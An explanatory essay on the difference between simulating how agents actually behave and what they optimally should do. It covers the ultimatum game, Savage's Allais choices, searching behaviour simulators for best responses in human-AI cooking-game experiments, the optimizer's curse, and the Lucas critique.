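# Simulating what agents actually do and what they optimally should do

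## What is the difference between asking what an agent will do and what it should do?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and game theory covers choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Researchers in both fields ask descriptive and normative questions. A descriptive question is about what an agent does or will do, such as whether a driver will take the motorway. A normative question is about what the agent should do, given its goals and information, such as whether the motorway would get the driver there sooner on average. The two answers often differ because drivers have habits and misread maps, and a researcher needs different facts to find each.

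The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity capable of deliberation and action, usually an individual person, such as the driver. Researchers also use the word for firms, animals and computer programs.

### Ten coins and two players

The ultimatum game illustrates the rest of the basic vocabulary. Two players, a proposer and a responder, have 10 coins to divide. The proposer offers some of the coins to the responder. If the responder accepts, the responder gets that amount and the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. They play only once and cannot haggle.

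A payoff is what a player gets from an outcome. If the proposer offers 4 coins and the responder accepts, the payoffs are 6 and 4. A strategy, or policy, is a rule that covers every situation the player may face. "Accept 3 coins or more, refuse anything less" is a strategy for the responder because it covers every possible offer, including those the proposer never makes. The expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If a proposer offers 2 coins and the responder has an even chance of accepting, the proposer is equally likely to get 8 coins or none, so the expected payoff is 4.

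A best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given pattern of behaviour by others. The proposer's best response to the responder who accepts 3 or more coins is to offer exactly 3, since a higher offer leaves the proposer with fewer coins and a lower one earns nothing. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. In one equilibrium of this game, the proposer offers 1 coin and the responder accepts any positive offer.

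There are others. Suppose the responder's rule is to refuse anything under 5. The proposer can then do no better than offer 5, and while the proposer does so the rule costs the responder nothing. It would cost coins if an offer of 2 ever did turn up, though, and for this reason game theorists often ask for more than equilibrium: a strategy that is best at every point the game could reach, whether or not play gets there. By that standard a responder who cares only about coins takes every positive offer, because 1 coin is more than none. (An offer of zero makes no difference either way.)

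Many real responders refuse small offers, so whether someone will accept 1 coin depends on the person. But anyone who wants only coins should accept it.

### Advice for real people

Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), added a third question, which they called prescriptive, about what would help real people choose better. They took normative analysis to be about idealised, super-intelligent people who have no anxieties and can do any calculation. Advice that suits such people may be useless to someone who is frightened, short of time or bad at arithmetic.

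They also gave each kind of model its own test. A descriptive model is good if it matches the choices people make, a normative model if it gives an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and a prescriptive model if it helps people decide better. Failing one test need not count against a model on another. When people refuse 1 coin, that is evidence against the prediction that they would accept, but not against the arithmetic. The same equations can also serve more than one purpose. Economists often use a model of perfectly consistent buyers as a first approximation to real ones, and the model then has to pass the descriptive test.

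A medical example in the chapter shows how the three questions differ. McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of every 100 people who have treatment A, 10 die during treatment, 30 have died by the end of the first year and 62 by the end of the fifth. Of every 100 who have treatment B, none die during treatment, but 21 have died by the end of the first year and 74 by the end of the fifth. Some participants read these figures as numbers of deaths, and others read them as numbers of survivors. Among those who read about deaths, 61% chose treatment B, compared with 37% of those who read about survivors.

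Descriptively, wording affects the choice, so anyone predicting what a patient will choose has to know how the doctor phrased the odds. Normatively, the wording is irrelevant, because both versions contain the same information. Neither point settles how a doctor should talk to a patient. Participants who saw both versions chose much as if they had read only about deaths, so presenting the two together may not solve the problem. Most participants who learned that they had been inconsistent were inclined to change one of their preferences but did not know which.

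Bell and colleagues suggest a way for such a patient, whom they name Ms Jones, to compare the two treatments. She imagines an urn of 100 balls, each marked with one outcome under A and one under B. The balls can be labelled so that the overall odds are correct and 78 of them carry the same outcome under both treatments. The choice of treatment changes nothing for those 78, so Ms Jones can set them aside and form an opinion more easily by considering only the other 22. Among these, A means 10 deaths during treatment and 12 people who live beyond five years, while B means 1 death within the first year and 21 deaths between the first year and the fifth.

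The device is not a proof. Ms Jones might expect to feel regret, and so ask whether she would find out how the other treatment would have turned out. If she cares about that, the balls with matching labels may not be all that matters to her, and an adviser has to decide how to treat that concern.

### What goes in and what comes out

A behaviour simulator takes a situation and returns what a given agent or population is likely to do, including its mistakes. An optimal-agent simulator takes a situation, a goal and any limits, such as a minute of thinking time, and returns the choice that best serves the goal within those limits.

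To simulate how a real responder would reply to an offer of 2 coins, the builder needs facts about that responder or similar people, such as how they have answered such offers before. The output will usually be a probability, such as a 60% chance of acceptance. To simulate an optimal responder, the builder needs only the rules and the goal of getting coins, and the simulator returns "accept".

The proposer's best offer depends on which offers the responder will accept. An optimal-agent simulator for the proposer therefore needs a description of the responder's behaviour, though it needs no facts about the proposer's own habits.

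Machine learning researchers make the same distinction. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) call a model descriptive if it captures observed decisions as they are, and normative if it specifies the best decisions, for example according to a utility function, which scores outcomes. They use the term "planner" for a mapping that takes a setting and a list of parameters and produces behaviour. The parameters describe what the agent values, how heavily it discounts the future and what it wrongly believes about its surroundings. An inverse planner works backwards from observed behaviour to parameters that would produce it. If a modeller specifies a goal, accurate beliefs and no limits, the planner produces optimal play. For the planner to simulate a particular person, somebody first has to observe that person's behaviour.

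In a forum discussion, *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, mattmacdermott (2023) remarked that building a perfect chess program is a different task from summarising how some arbitrary program plays, and that one could attempt the summary without knowing the rules of chess.

### Optimal for what?

We can't say which choice is optimal without first stating a goal. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, treats every claim about optimality as conditional on what counts as things going well and on the agent's limits. A psychologist may stipulate the goal, for example by counting only coins in the ultimatum game. A biologist may use the number of offspring, and an economist may infer the goal from the agent's own choices. The goal in a normative model is therefore sometimes the agent's own and sometimes the modeller's. Fischhoff (2010), in *Judgment and decision making*, says that normative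 analysis identifies the best course of action given the decision maker's values.

The optimal reply can change with the responder's goal. A responder who wants to finish as far ahead of the proposer as possible should refuse every offer below 5. Accepting 3 coins, for example, means finishing 4 behind, while refusing leaves the two players level. A refusal alone does not show whether a real person has a goal like this or is making a mistake.

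Goals need not be measured in money or any other natural unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the standard way of measuring them with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This order doesn't show how strong the preferences are, so we can offer the person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the lottery seems as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. Decision theorists call such numbers utilities. Under the orthodox normative rule, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, but which outcomes to prefer is up to the agent.

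### Savage's lunch

An expert on how people should choose is still a person whose behaviour one can try to predict. In May 1952 the American statistician Leonard Savage was at a symposium in Paris to present axioms for rational choice. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks options by expected utility. During a lunch break, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs the episode in detail.

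In the dollar version that Savage later published, the first choice is between Gamble 1, which pays $500,000 for certain, and Gamble 2, which pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.1, $500,000 with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01. The second choice is between Gamble 3, which pays $500,000 with probability 0.11 and otherwise nothing, and Gamble 4, which pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

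His own axioms rule out that pair of preferences. Let *u* be the utility of $500,000 and *v* the utility of $2,500,000, and set the utility of winning nothing at 0. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that *u* > 0.1*v* + 0.89*u*, or 0.11*u* > 0.1*v*. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that 0.1*v* > 0.11*u*, which contradicts the first inequality.

Savage could have dropped an axiom or changed a preference. To decide, he pictured all four gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

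| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

For tickets 12 to 100, the two gambles in each pair pay the same, so Savage set those tickets aside, much as Ms Jones sets aside her 78 balls. On the remaining eleven tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the certain money, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had corrected an error but still felt drawn to his original preferences.

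A simulator of Savage's behaviour at lunch should predict that he picks Gambles 1 and 4. A simulator of an optimal agent, built on his axioms, cannot favour that pair, whatever the utilities. The axioms allow either 1 with 3 or 2 with 4, and Savage chose between those pairs by his own preference for the certain $500,000. He looked at the gambles in a new way, consulted his preferences about eleven tickets, and reached a conclusion that happened to fit the axioms. Dietrich and colleagues stress that he did not argue from what rationality requires.

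Many people choose as he first did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which 17 of 29 subjects showed the same pattern. Allais never accepted that this was an error, and he challenged the principle that lets a chooser ignore tickets that pay the same in both gambles. Expected utility still has wide support as a standard for how people ought to choose, but few researchers now think it accurately describes how they do.

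## How is a simulator of real behaviour searched for the best strategy?

Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game has a behaviour simulator that predicts the chance that a responder accepts any given offer. The proposer can use it to work out what to offer by trial and error, even though the simulator doesn't recommend an offer. The proposer makes each offer to the simulated responder many times, averages the coins earned, and chooses the offer with the highest average.

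The same procedure works in any game for which someone has a simulator of the other players:

1. Choose a goal, and give every outcome a payoff that reflects it.
2. List the strategies to compare.
3. Play one strategy from start to finish, taking all the other players' moves from the simulator.
4. Repeat this many times, because simulated people, like real ones, do not always do the same thing, and average the payoffs.
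5. Do the same for every other strategy on the list, and keep the one with the highest average.

The searcher treats the other players as part of the environment, much as a sailor planning a route treats the wind. The searcher needs to know how often the players take each action, but doesn't need a theory of what they ought to do.

In symbols, let *M*(*a* | *s*) be the simulator's probability that the others do *a* when the searcher plays strategy *s*, and let *u*(*s*, *a*) be the searcher's payoff when that happens. The procedure looks for

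best strategy = argmax over *s* of Σ *M*(*a* | *s*) × *u*(*s*, *a*)

where the sum runs over everything the others might do, and "argmax" means the *s* that makes the sum as large as possible. The sum is the expected payoff of *s*, so the procedure finds the best response to the simulated behaviour. The averages from the trial runs are estimates of that sum.

In the formula, only *M* describes the other players, and only *u* describes the searcher's goal. Someone who believes the other players play optimally can keep the formula and replace *M* with a model in which those players always do what is best for themselves.

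### The best offer to an imperfect responder

Suppose the simulator returns the invented acceptance rates in the second column below. The last column shows what the proposer would expect from a model of an optimal responder who cares only about coins and so accepts every positive offer.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Coins kept if accepted | Expected payoff | Expected payoff with an optimal responder |
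|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 2 | 35% | 8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 3 | 60% | 7 | 4.2 | 7 |
| 4 | 90% | 6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

The best offer is 4 coins. Offers above 5 cannot beat it, because they leave the proposer with at most 4 coins. If the responder is modelled as optimal, the best offer is 1 coin, and the proposer expects to keep 9. Against the responders in the table, that offer would earn the proposer an average of 1.8 coins, a third of what an offer of 4 earns.

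These responders often make mistakes if only coins count, but 4 is still the optimal offer to make them. The proposer uses a description of their imperfect behaviour to work out what it should do.

The acceptance rates don't have to be exact. An offer of 4 beats an even split as long as responders accept it more than about 83% of the time. It beats an offer of 3 unless they accept 3 coins more than 77% of the time. If the proposer tries each offer only 20 times, there is about a 13% chance that the offer of 4 will look worse than the even split through bad luck. With 100 tries, the chance falls to about 2%.

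When there are only a few options, such as five possible offers, each can be tested in the simulator. A game with six possible actions at each of 400 time steps has 6⁴⁰⁰ possible action sequences, too many for any computer to try. For such games, researchers use planning algorithms, which discard unpromising plans early, or reinforcement learning, in which a program plays against the simulator repeatedly and shifts towards whatever has earned more. Either method may find a good strategy but miss the best one.

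Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers on how real people play the game. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders refused less often when the offered share or the total amount of money was larger.

The 16% covers offers of every size, so a proposer can't take it as the risk of any particular offer. Most responders reject offers of 20% or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*, a paper on pooled results from this and a related game. With ten coins, the proposer's expected payoff is therefore below 4.5 coins for an offer of 1 and below 4 for an offer of 2. An even split has a higher expected payoff than either if at least nine in ten responders accept it.

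The same paper points out that proposers may make generous offers because they want to be fair or because they fear a refusal. These motives are hard to tell apart because, as the table shows, a proposer who wanted only coins would offer 4 of the 10, which is also the average share offered in real experiments.

In the 2004 version of their study, Oosterbeek and colleagues report that responders' behaviour varies by world region, while proposers' does not. A simulator fitted to responders in one region may therefore mislead a proposer in another. It is also slightly odd that proposers don't vary if they choose the best offer for local responders, though the regional differences may be too small to change which offer is best.

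### Should a player assume that the others are rational?

The search needs probabilities for what the other players will do, and game theorists have disagreed about where a player should get them. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) treated other players' moves as just another uncertainty. Game theorists had mostly looked for "solution concepts", such as equilibrium, that specify how rational players will play. Kadane and Larkey thought this approach had blurred the line between normative and descriptive theories.

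The philosopher Isaac Levi summarised their argument in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998). In his summary, a player should maximise expected utility given the probabilities she assigns to the others' moves, but no standard of rationality fixes those probabilities. The other players' goals, whether they are rational, and whether they think she is rational are all questions of fact. She should use all the evidence she has about how they have behaved and how they are likely to behave now.

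Rational players therefore need not end up in an equilibrium. Suppose two friends have lost their phones and want to find each other. Ana has good reason to think Ben will go to the station, so she goes there. Ben has equally good reason to think Ana will go to the café, so he goes there. Both chose well given what they knew, but this isn't an equilibrium, because either would have done better by going to the other place.

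In *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, Kadane and Larkey (1983) complained that researchers often confuse theories of how people act with theories of how they should act, and that poor methods for testing models prolong the confusion. They believed the confusion held back both advice and prediction.

The game theorist John Harsanyi disagreed. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), he described solution concepts as attempts to say exactly what rational action means when all the players expect one another to be rational. He argued that a player who refuses to use them throws away the important information that the others are rational and expect the same of her. He added that the normative theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

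Such information can be valuable. *Howard Raiffa and Our Responsibility to Rationality* (Zeckhauser, 2017) contains an example that shows this, although he uses it for another purpose. In it, you think a surgeon's chance of performing an operation successfully is equally likely to be anything from 30% to 90%. The surgeon knows the true figure and will operate only if it is at least 50%. If she chooses to operate, you can rule out everything below 50%, and your best estimate rises from 60% to 70%. You learn this from her choice only because you know she chooses sensibly.

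Kadane and Larkey could accept all of that, since the surgeon's good sense enters the calculation as a known fact about her. They objected to assuming rationality when it should be investigated. Harsanyi's point is therefore more a claim about what belongs in the simulator than an alternative to the search procedure, and how much weight it deserves depends on the players. For example, assuming that responders in the ultimatum game simply maximise their coins predicts their behaviour badly.

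Roger Myerson, another game theorist, raised a more awkward problem in 1991, in a passage quoted in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Wang, 2011). To predict the others, a player may imagine being in their position. But they are trying to predict her as well, so she can't work out what they will do until she knows what an intelligent person would expect her to do, which is the question she started with. Myerson concluded that she would have to solve everybody's problem at once, which brings her back to finding an equilibrium.

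The circle arises only if she predicts people by reasoning from their point of view, so she can avoid it by using a simulator fitted to records of what people have done. It also does not arise for the proposer in the ultimatum game, because the responder sees the offer before replying and has nothing to predict.

Where records are scarce, Wang limits this circular reasoning with a method called adversarial risk analysis. The player considers how many steps ahead the opponent thinks. An opponent who does not strategise treats her moves as random. A slightly more careful one models her thinking, and a still more careful one models her model of him. There is evidence that people look only one or two steps ahead, depending on the game, so she need not consider endless levels. *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation. The player writes down her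 beliefs about the opponent's goals, abilities and way of reasoning, then solves the problem from his side. Because she is unsure about all of these, she gets probabilities for his actions rather than a single prediction. She can then use them as *M* and search as before.

### One-sided advice

Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, also combined description with advice in a practical method for negotiators. Tsay and Bazerman (2009) recount in *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation* that his 1982 book dropped game theory's assumption that negotiators are "impeccably rational, supersmart people". He wanted to give one negotiator the best available advice, and for that he needed research on how the other negotiator was likely to behave.

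Raiffa usually drew a decision as a tree, with branches for the options and for the events that might follow. An oil company's tree might have one branch for finding oil and another for a dry well, each with a probability. Zeckhauser explains that negotiation analysis uses the same kind of tree but replaces chance events with other people's decisions. A negotiator's tree has one branch where the other side accepts and another where it refuses.

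*Decision Analysis* (Raiffa, 2002) mentions a negotiator who has to decide whether to keep talking or break off and act alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she can either sell a painting for $50,000 today or turn that buyer down and hold out for $80,000 from a collector, with nothing to fall back on if the collector refuses. Holding out has the higher expected payoff if the collector is more than 62.5% (50/80) likely to agree. A proof that a sensible collector would agree helps her only to the extent that this collector is sensible.

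Research on real negotiators can supply such probabilities. Tsay and Bazerman describe a 1996 study in which people preferred an outcome of $7 for each side to one that gave them $8 and the other side $10, which suggests that they cared about more than their own share. They also report that negotiators tend to value a concession less once their opponent has made it, which an adviser can plan for. James Sebenius, reviewing the field in *Negotiation Analysis* (1992), noted that advice to one side need not assume that the other is fully rational. He wrote that analysts therefore tend to focus less on finding a unique equilibrium and more on how each possible action changes the likely outcomes.

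### What it costs to expect perfect play

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. The distinction between zero-sum games and others is central to conventional game theory, but Kadane and Larkey thought it looked unimportant on their approach. That is reasonable for a player with accurate beliefs about the others, because the search runs the same way in every game. The distinction still matters a great deal to a player who wrongly expects the others to play optimally.

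*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which a computer program moves first, assuming that a person will then make the best reply. In the zero-sum game, the program moves right, which would earn it 3 against the best reply. The person makes a mistake, and the program gets 7. In the other game, both players receive the same payoff. The program moves left, which would earn them 8 each if the person made the best reply. The person makes a mistake here too, and they get 1 each, the worst result in the game.

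Let *u*(*s*, *a*) be the first player's payoff from strategy *s* when the other player replies with *a*, and let *a*\* be the other player's best reply. In a zero-sum game, the best reply is the one that leaves the first player with the least, so *u*(*s*, *a*) ≥ *u*(*s*, *a*\*) for every other reply *a*, and the other player's mistakes can only help the first player. In a game with a shared payoff, the best reply is the one that gives the first player the most, so *u*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *u*(*s*, *a*\*), and mistakes can only hurt. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the zero-sum case explains why programs that had practised only against other programs could beat human experts at competitive games such as Go.

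The ultimatum game is not zero-sum, because both players get nothing if the responder refuses the offer. This is why a proposer who expects optimal responders does so badly with the responders in the table.

Even in a zero-sum game, planning for a perfect opponent is safe but not always best. Wang warns that someone who guards against the worst case may miss better results that a real opponent would have allowed. His main application is a convoy that must cross a road network where attackers have hidden bombs. Both sides choose once, in advance. His small example network has four routes and six junctions where a bomb could be.

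To see the difference between the two ways of planning, suppose that the attacker has one bomb and that the convoy loses 1 unit if it passes it. Every route goes through junctions 3 and 6. A perfect attacker puts the bomb at one of those and hits the convoy whichever way it goes. Now suppose instead that, in past attacks, the bomb was at junction 1 in 50% of cases, at junction 3 in 20%, at junctions 2 and 4 in 10% each, and at junctions 5 and 6 in 5% each. (These figures are invented.)

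| Route | Junctions passed | Loss against a perfect attacker | Expected loss given past attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5, 4, 6 | 1 | 0.90 |
| B | 1, 3, 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 2, 3, 5, 4, 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| D | 2, 3, 6 | 1 | 0.35 |

A commander who plans for a perfect attacker has no reason to prefer any of the four routes. One who uses the records takes route D, which adds no risk because the loss against a perfect attacker is 1 on every route. This calculation covers only a single trip. Attackers who notice that every convoy takes route D can move their bombs, so a commander who sends convoys every week needs a simulator of how attackers respond to past route choices.

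Relatedly, Kadane and Larkey observed that the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more in their approach than in conventional game theory. The formula represents this by making *M* depend on *s*. When the others can watch and react, today's choice changes the behaviour the player will face tomorrow, and the simulator has to capture that change.

### Learning to cook with people

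Carroll and colleagues tested their claim about cooperation in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The cooks can block each other, and in one of the five kitchens neither can make soup alone.

The researchers recorded pairs of people playing together, with about 16 usable games for each kitchen. They divided the recordings into two sets and trained a neural network on each to predict what a person would do next in a given situation, a technique called behaviour cloning. Of the two resulting simulators for each kitchen, they used one for training and the other as the human in tests, so that a program would not be tested with the partner it had practised with.

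They then trained cooking programs by reinforcement learning. Some practised with copies of themselves (self-play), some within a small population of programs all learning at once, and others with the simulated person. For this last group, the researchers built the simulated person's moves into the environment, as in the search procedure above. In most kitchens, these programs began with self-play and gradually switched to the simulated person. Without the initial self-play, they tended to stand back and let the simulated person earn all the points.

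Programs trained by self-play or in a population scored very well with partners like themselves and much worse with the simulated person used in the tests. They struggled to match even a program that imitated human play. Programs trained with a simulated person did better.

Part of the drop was unavoidable, because a partner who makes mistakes delivers less soup. To see how much was avoidable, the researchers also trained a program directly on the simulator used in the tests. With the same imperfect partner, this program scored far higher than the self-play programs did. Much of their loss therefore came from how they responded to the partner.

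In the two-pot kitchen, for example, the self-play programs had learned to use only the top pot. When a human partner started filling the bottom one, the program stood waiting for someone to deliver soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play programs usually relied on everyone going round in one particular direction, and they kept bumping into people who went the other way until the person gave up and moved. Programs trained with the simulated person used both pots, and when carrying onions they tended to follow whichever direction their human partner had chosen.

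Sixty people recruited online then each played in all five kitchens with one type of program. The programs trained with a simulated person earned more than both other types in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two. Over all five, their advantage was statistically significant against both self-play (*p* = 0.01) and population training (*p* < 0.01).

This result is less secure than the one with simulated partners. The researchers removed 41 games before the analysis, including many in which the participants weren't trying to cook and seemed to be testing what would break the program. With those games put back, the advantage over population training remained, but the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06).

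Carroll and colleagues suggest some reasons why the effect was weaker with real people. Real people learned the programs' habits during the game and worked around them, which the simulated person could not do. This mostly helped the self-play programs, which had the most habits to work around. The simulator also imitated human play poorly in two of the kitchens. A separate planning program showed more clearly how much the search depends on an accurate simulator. It did well with an exact model of its partner, but with the slightly different model built from the other half of the recordings it often got stuck in loops, partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from the players' choices to save computing time.

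Variety in training, rather than the simulated person's resemblance to people, might explain the main result. A simulated person is more erratic than a fully trained program, so a learner that practises with one meets a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues doubted this explanation, partly because population training is also supposed to provide variety and had the same problems as self-play. But they conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of what the self-play programs had lost.

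### Good partners without human data

More recent work suggests they were right to concede it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a program for the same cooking game without any recordings of people. They first trained a group of programs through self-play in many automatically generated kitchens. They saved a copy of each program early in training, when it still played badly, and again at a middle and a late stage. Then they trained a new program to cooperate with the whole collection, again in varied kitchens. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner's next move.

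In the test, 73 people each played a short game with the new program and with five others, in random order, in one of two kitchens. The new program earned more on average than any of the others, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other five had trained in both. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating to play with.

The varied partners seem to have helped beyond the effect of the varied maps. Zhang and colleagues used a second, simpler game in which two players earn points by standing on the same one of two goals. When both the map and the partner were new, a rival program trained by self-play on varied maps, without varied partners, earned about half as much as the program trained with the collection.

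The new program adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation, it is holding an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion and another contains two. With a capable partner, it uses the nearest pot and leaves the partner to bring the last onion, but with a weak partner it tends to go to the pot that needs only one more, so that at least one soup gets made. When it played with people, the researchers could read an estimate of each person's skill from its internal state, and this estimate loosely matched how much experience people said they had with the game.

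So a program does not need data about people to cooperate well with them, at least in this game. That counts against a strong reading of the 2019 result, but the search procedure still applies. Zhang and colleagues trained their program to find the strategy with the highest average payoff across its collection of partners, so the collection serves as *M* in the formula. It is a rough guess at how a stranger might behave, including incompetently. The collection does not reflect which kinds of partner are common among people, but the program partly makes up for this by working out during the game which kind it has.

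The experiment does not show whether recordings of people would have helped further. None of the five rivals had trained with a model that imitated human play, so nobody has yet compared the two approaches with these 73 people, the same kitchens and the same amount of training.

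## When does searching a behaviour simulator give bad advice?

The search finds the strategy that earns the most in the simulator. That strategy can do badly with real people, even when the simulator predicts their behaviour well in ordinary conditions.

### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a searcher tests ten strategies that would each really earn 5 on average. Because the number of runs is limited, each estimate has a standard error of 1, so it is typically about 1 too high or too low. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 6.5 on average, so a searcher who adopts that strategy will overestimate its earnings by about 1.5 on average.

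*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest one favours strategies that were lucky in testing, so the chosen strategy's estimate tends to be too high. This overestimate grows with the number of options. It averages 0.85 standard errors with three equally good options and about 2 with 30, according to figures quoted in lukeprog's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

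The exaggeration is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options spaced evenly apart. With a gap of one standard error between neighbours, the winner looks 0.54 too good, and the best option wins 73% of the time. With a gap of two, these figures are 0.21 and 92%. (The original paper had put the exaggeration at only 0.22 and 0.05, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

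The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but does not necessarily make the choice bad. The searcher with ten equal strategies loses nothing by picking any one of them. But if that searcher also has a safe option known to be worth 6, the inflated estimate of 6.5 will lead the searcher to reject it for a strategy that is worth less.

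The choice can also go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on lukeprog's post describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of how many it holds. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 5 fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds.

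Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief, using Bayes' rule, before comparing the options. Suppose the chooser thought beforehand that boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The variance of that belief is 25, and the variance of the dice error is 66.5. If both are roughly bell-shaped, the adjusted estimate for the box marked 60 is

45 + 25/(25 + 66.5) × (60 − 45) ≈ 49.1

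which makes the exact 50 the better choice. The answer depends on the prior, though. With a standard deviation of 10, the same sum gives about 54 and the chooser takes the wrong box. Another reader of the post complained that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and that is a real weakness when nobody has records of similar choices. Where such records exist, adjustments of this kind can work well. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports with five co-authors that their version reduced bias more than existing methods did, both in simulations and on real data at Meta, the company that owns Facebook.

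A simpler check is to run the winning strategy again with fresh random draws and keep only the new results. This removes the luck in the draws but not the errors in the simulator, which will inflate the strategy's score again. To catch those errors, the searcher needs either a trial with real people or a second simulator built from separate records, like the one Carroll and colleagues kept for testing in the cooking game.

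### Offers that nobody has made

The invented responders in the previous section accept 4 coins 90% of the time and 5 coins every time. Suppose all the recorded offers were of 4 or 5 coins, and the simulator extends a straight line through those two acceptance rates to predict the rest. It then predicts that responders accept 3 coins 80% of the time and 2 coins 70% of the time. Each of these offers seems to earn the proposer an average of 5.6 coins, compared with 5.4 for an offer of 4. A proposer who follows the search will therefore offer 2 or 3 coins, and will actually earn an average of 2.8 or 4.2 respectively.

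The simulator was accurate for every offer in the records. Ordinary use would never have exposed its errors, because ordinary proposers don't make low offers. A searcher tries everything, and will prefer an unusual strategy whenever the simulator overestimates its payoff. In a game with many steps, small departures from normal play can add up to a situation unlike any in the records. Even slight errors can matter, as when the planning program in the cooking game got stuck in loops.

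The proposer could limit the search to offers near the recorded ones, but would then miss any good strategy that nobody has tried. Lowering estimates that are based on little evidence is less restrictive. If the stakes allow it, the best option is to make a few offers of 2 and 3 coins to real responders and add the results to the records.

### When people respond to the new strategy

A simulator may also be right about how people behave now but wrong about how they will behave once the searcher acts on its advice. The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of his own field in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time forecast the economy with equations fitted to past data, and used the same equations to compare government policies. Lucas argued that the equations' success at forecasting was no evidence that the comparisons were sound.

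His best-known example concerns inflation. In past data, output tended to be higher and unemployment lower when prices rose quickly, which suggested that a government could buy lasting prosperity by accepting more inflation. Lucas explained the pattern with a simple model. A seller sees the price of its own goods but not the general level of prices. When its price rises, it can't tell whether demand for its goods has grown or everything is getting dearer, so it treats part of the rise as real and produces more. Across the whole economy, this gives

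output above trend = *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

where *k* measures how strongly sellers respond.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *k* is 0.5 and sellers expect 2% inflation. In years when inflation reaches 4%, output is 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1% above trend. A government that searches a simulator fitted to those years will find that 4% inflation every year keeps output 1% above trend. But once sellers expect 4%, the extra output is 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0, so output returns to trend while inflation stays at 4%. The value of *k* may also fall if the general price level becomes more erratic, because sellers then attribute more of each price rise to inflation and respond less.

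Lucas argued that some of these changes come at once, so the old equations can fail even in the first few months. For example, if a government announces a temporary income tax, people who base their spending on their long-run income will spend only a little less. A simulator fitted to more lasting changes in income will predict a larger cut in spending.

Lucas recommended comparing lasting rules, which the government explains publicly, and modelling how people's behaviour depends on the rule. In the search procedure, *M*(*a* | *s*) has to describe behaviour under the new *s*, but the records come from the old one. To predict that behaviour, he assumed that people choose what is best for them once they understand the rule. This puts a model of optimal choice inside the behaviour simulator, which is then only as good as that assumption. Marcellino and Salmon observe that some economists accept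 the critique almost without question, while many ignore it.

The critique is weaker when the other agents can't learn that anything has changed. A responder who meets a stranger once can't know whether the stranger's strategy is new.

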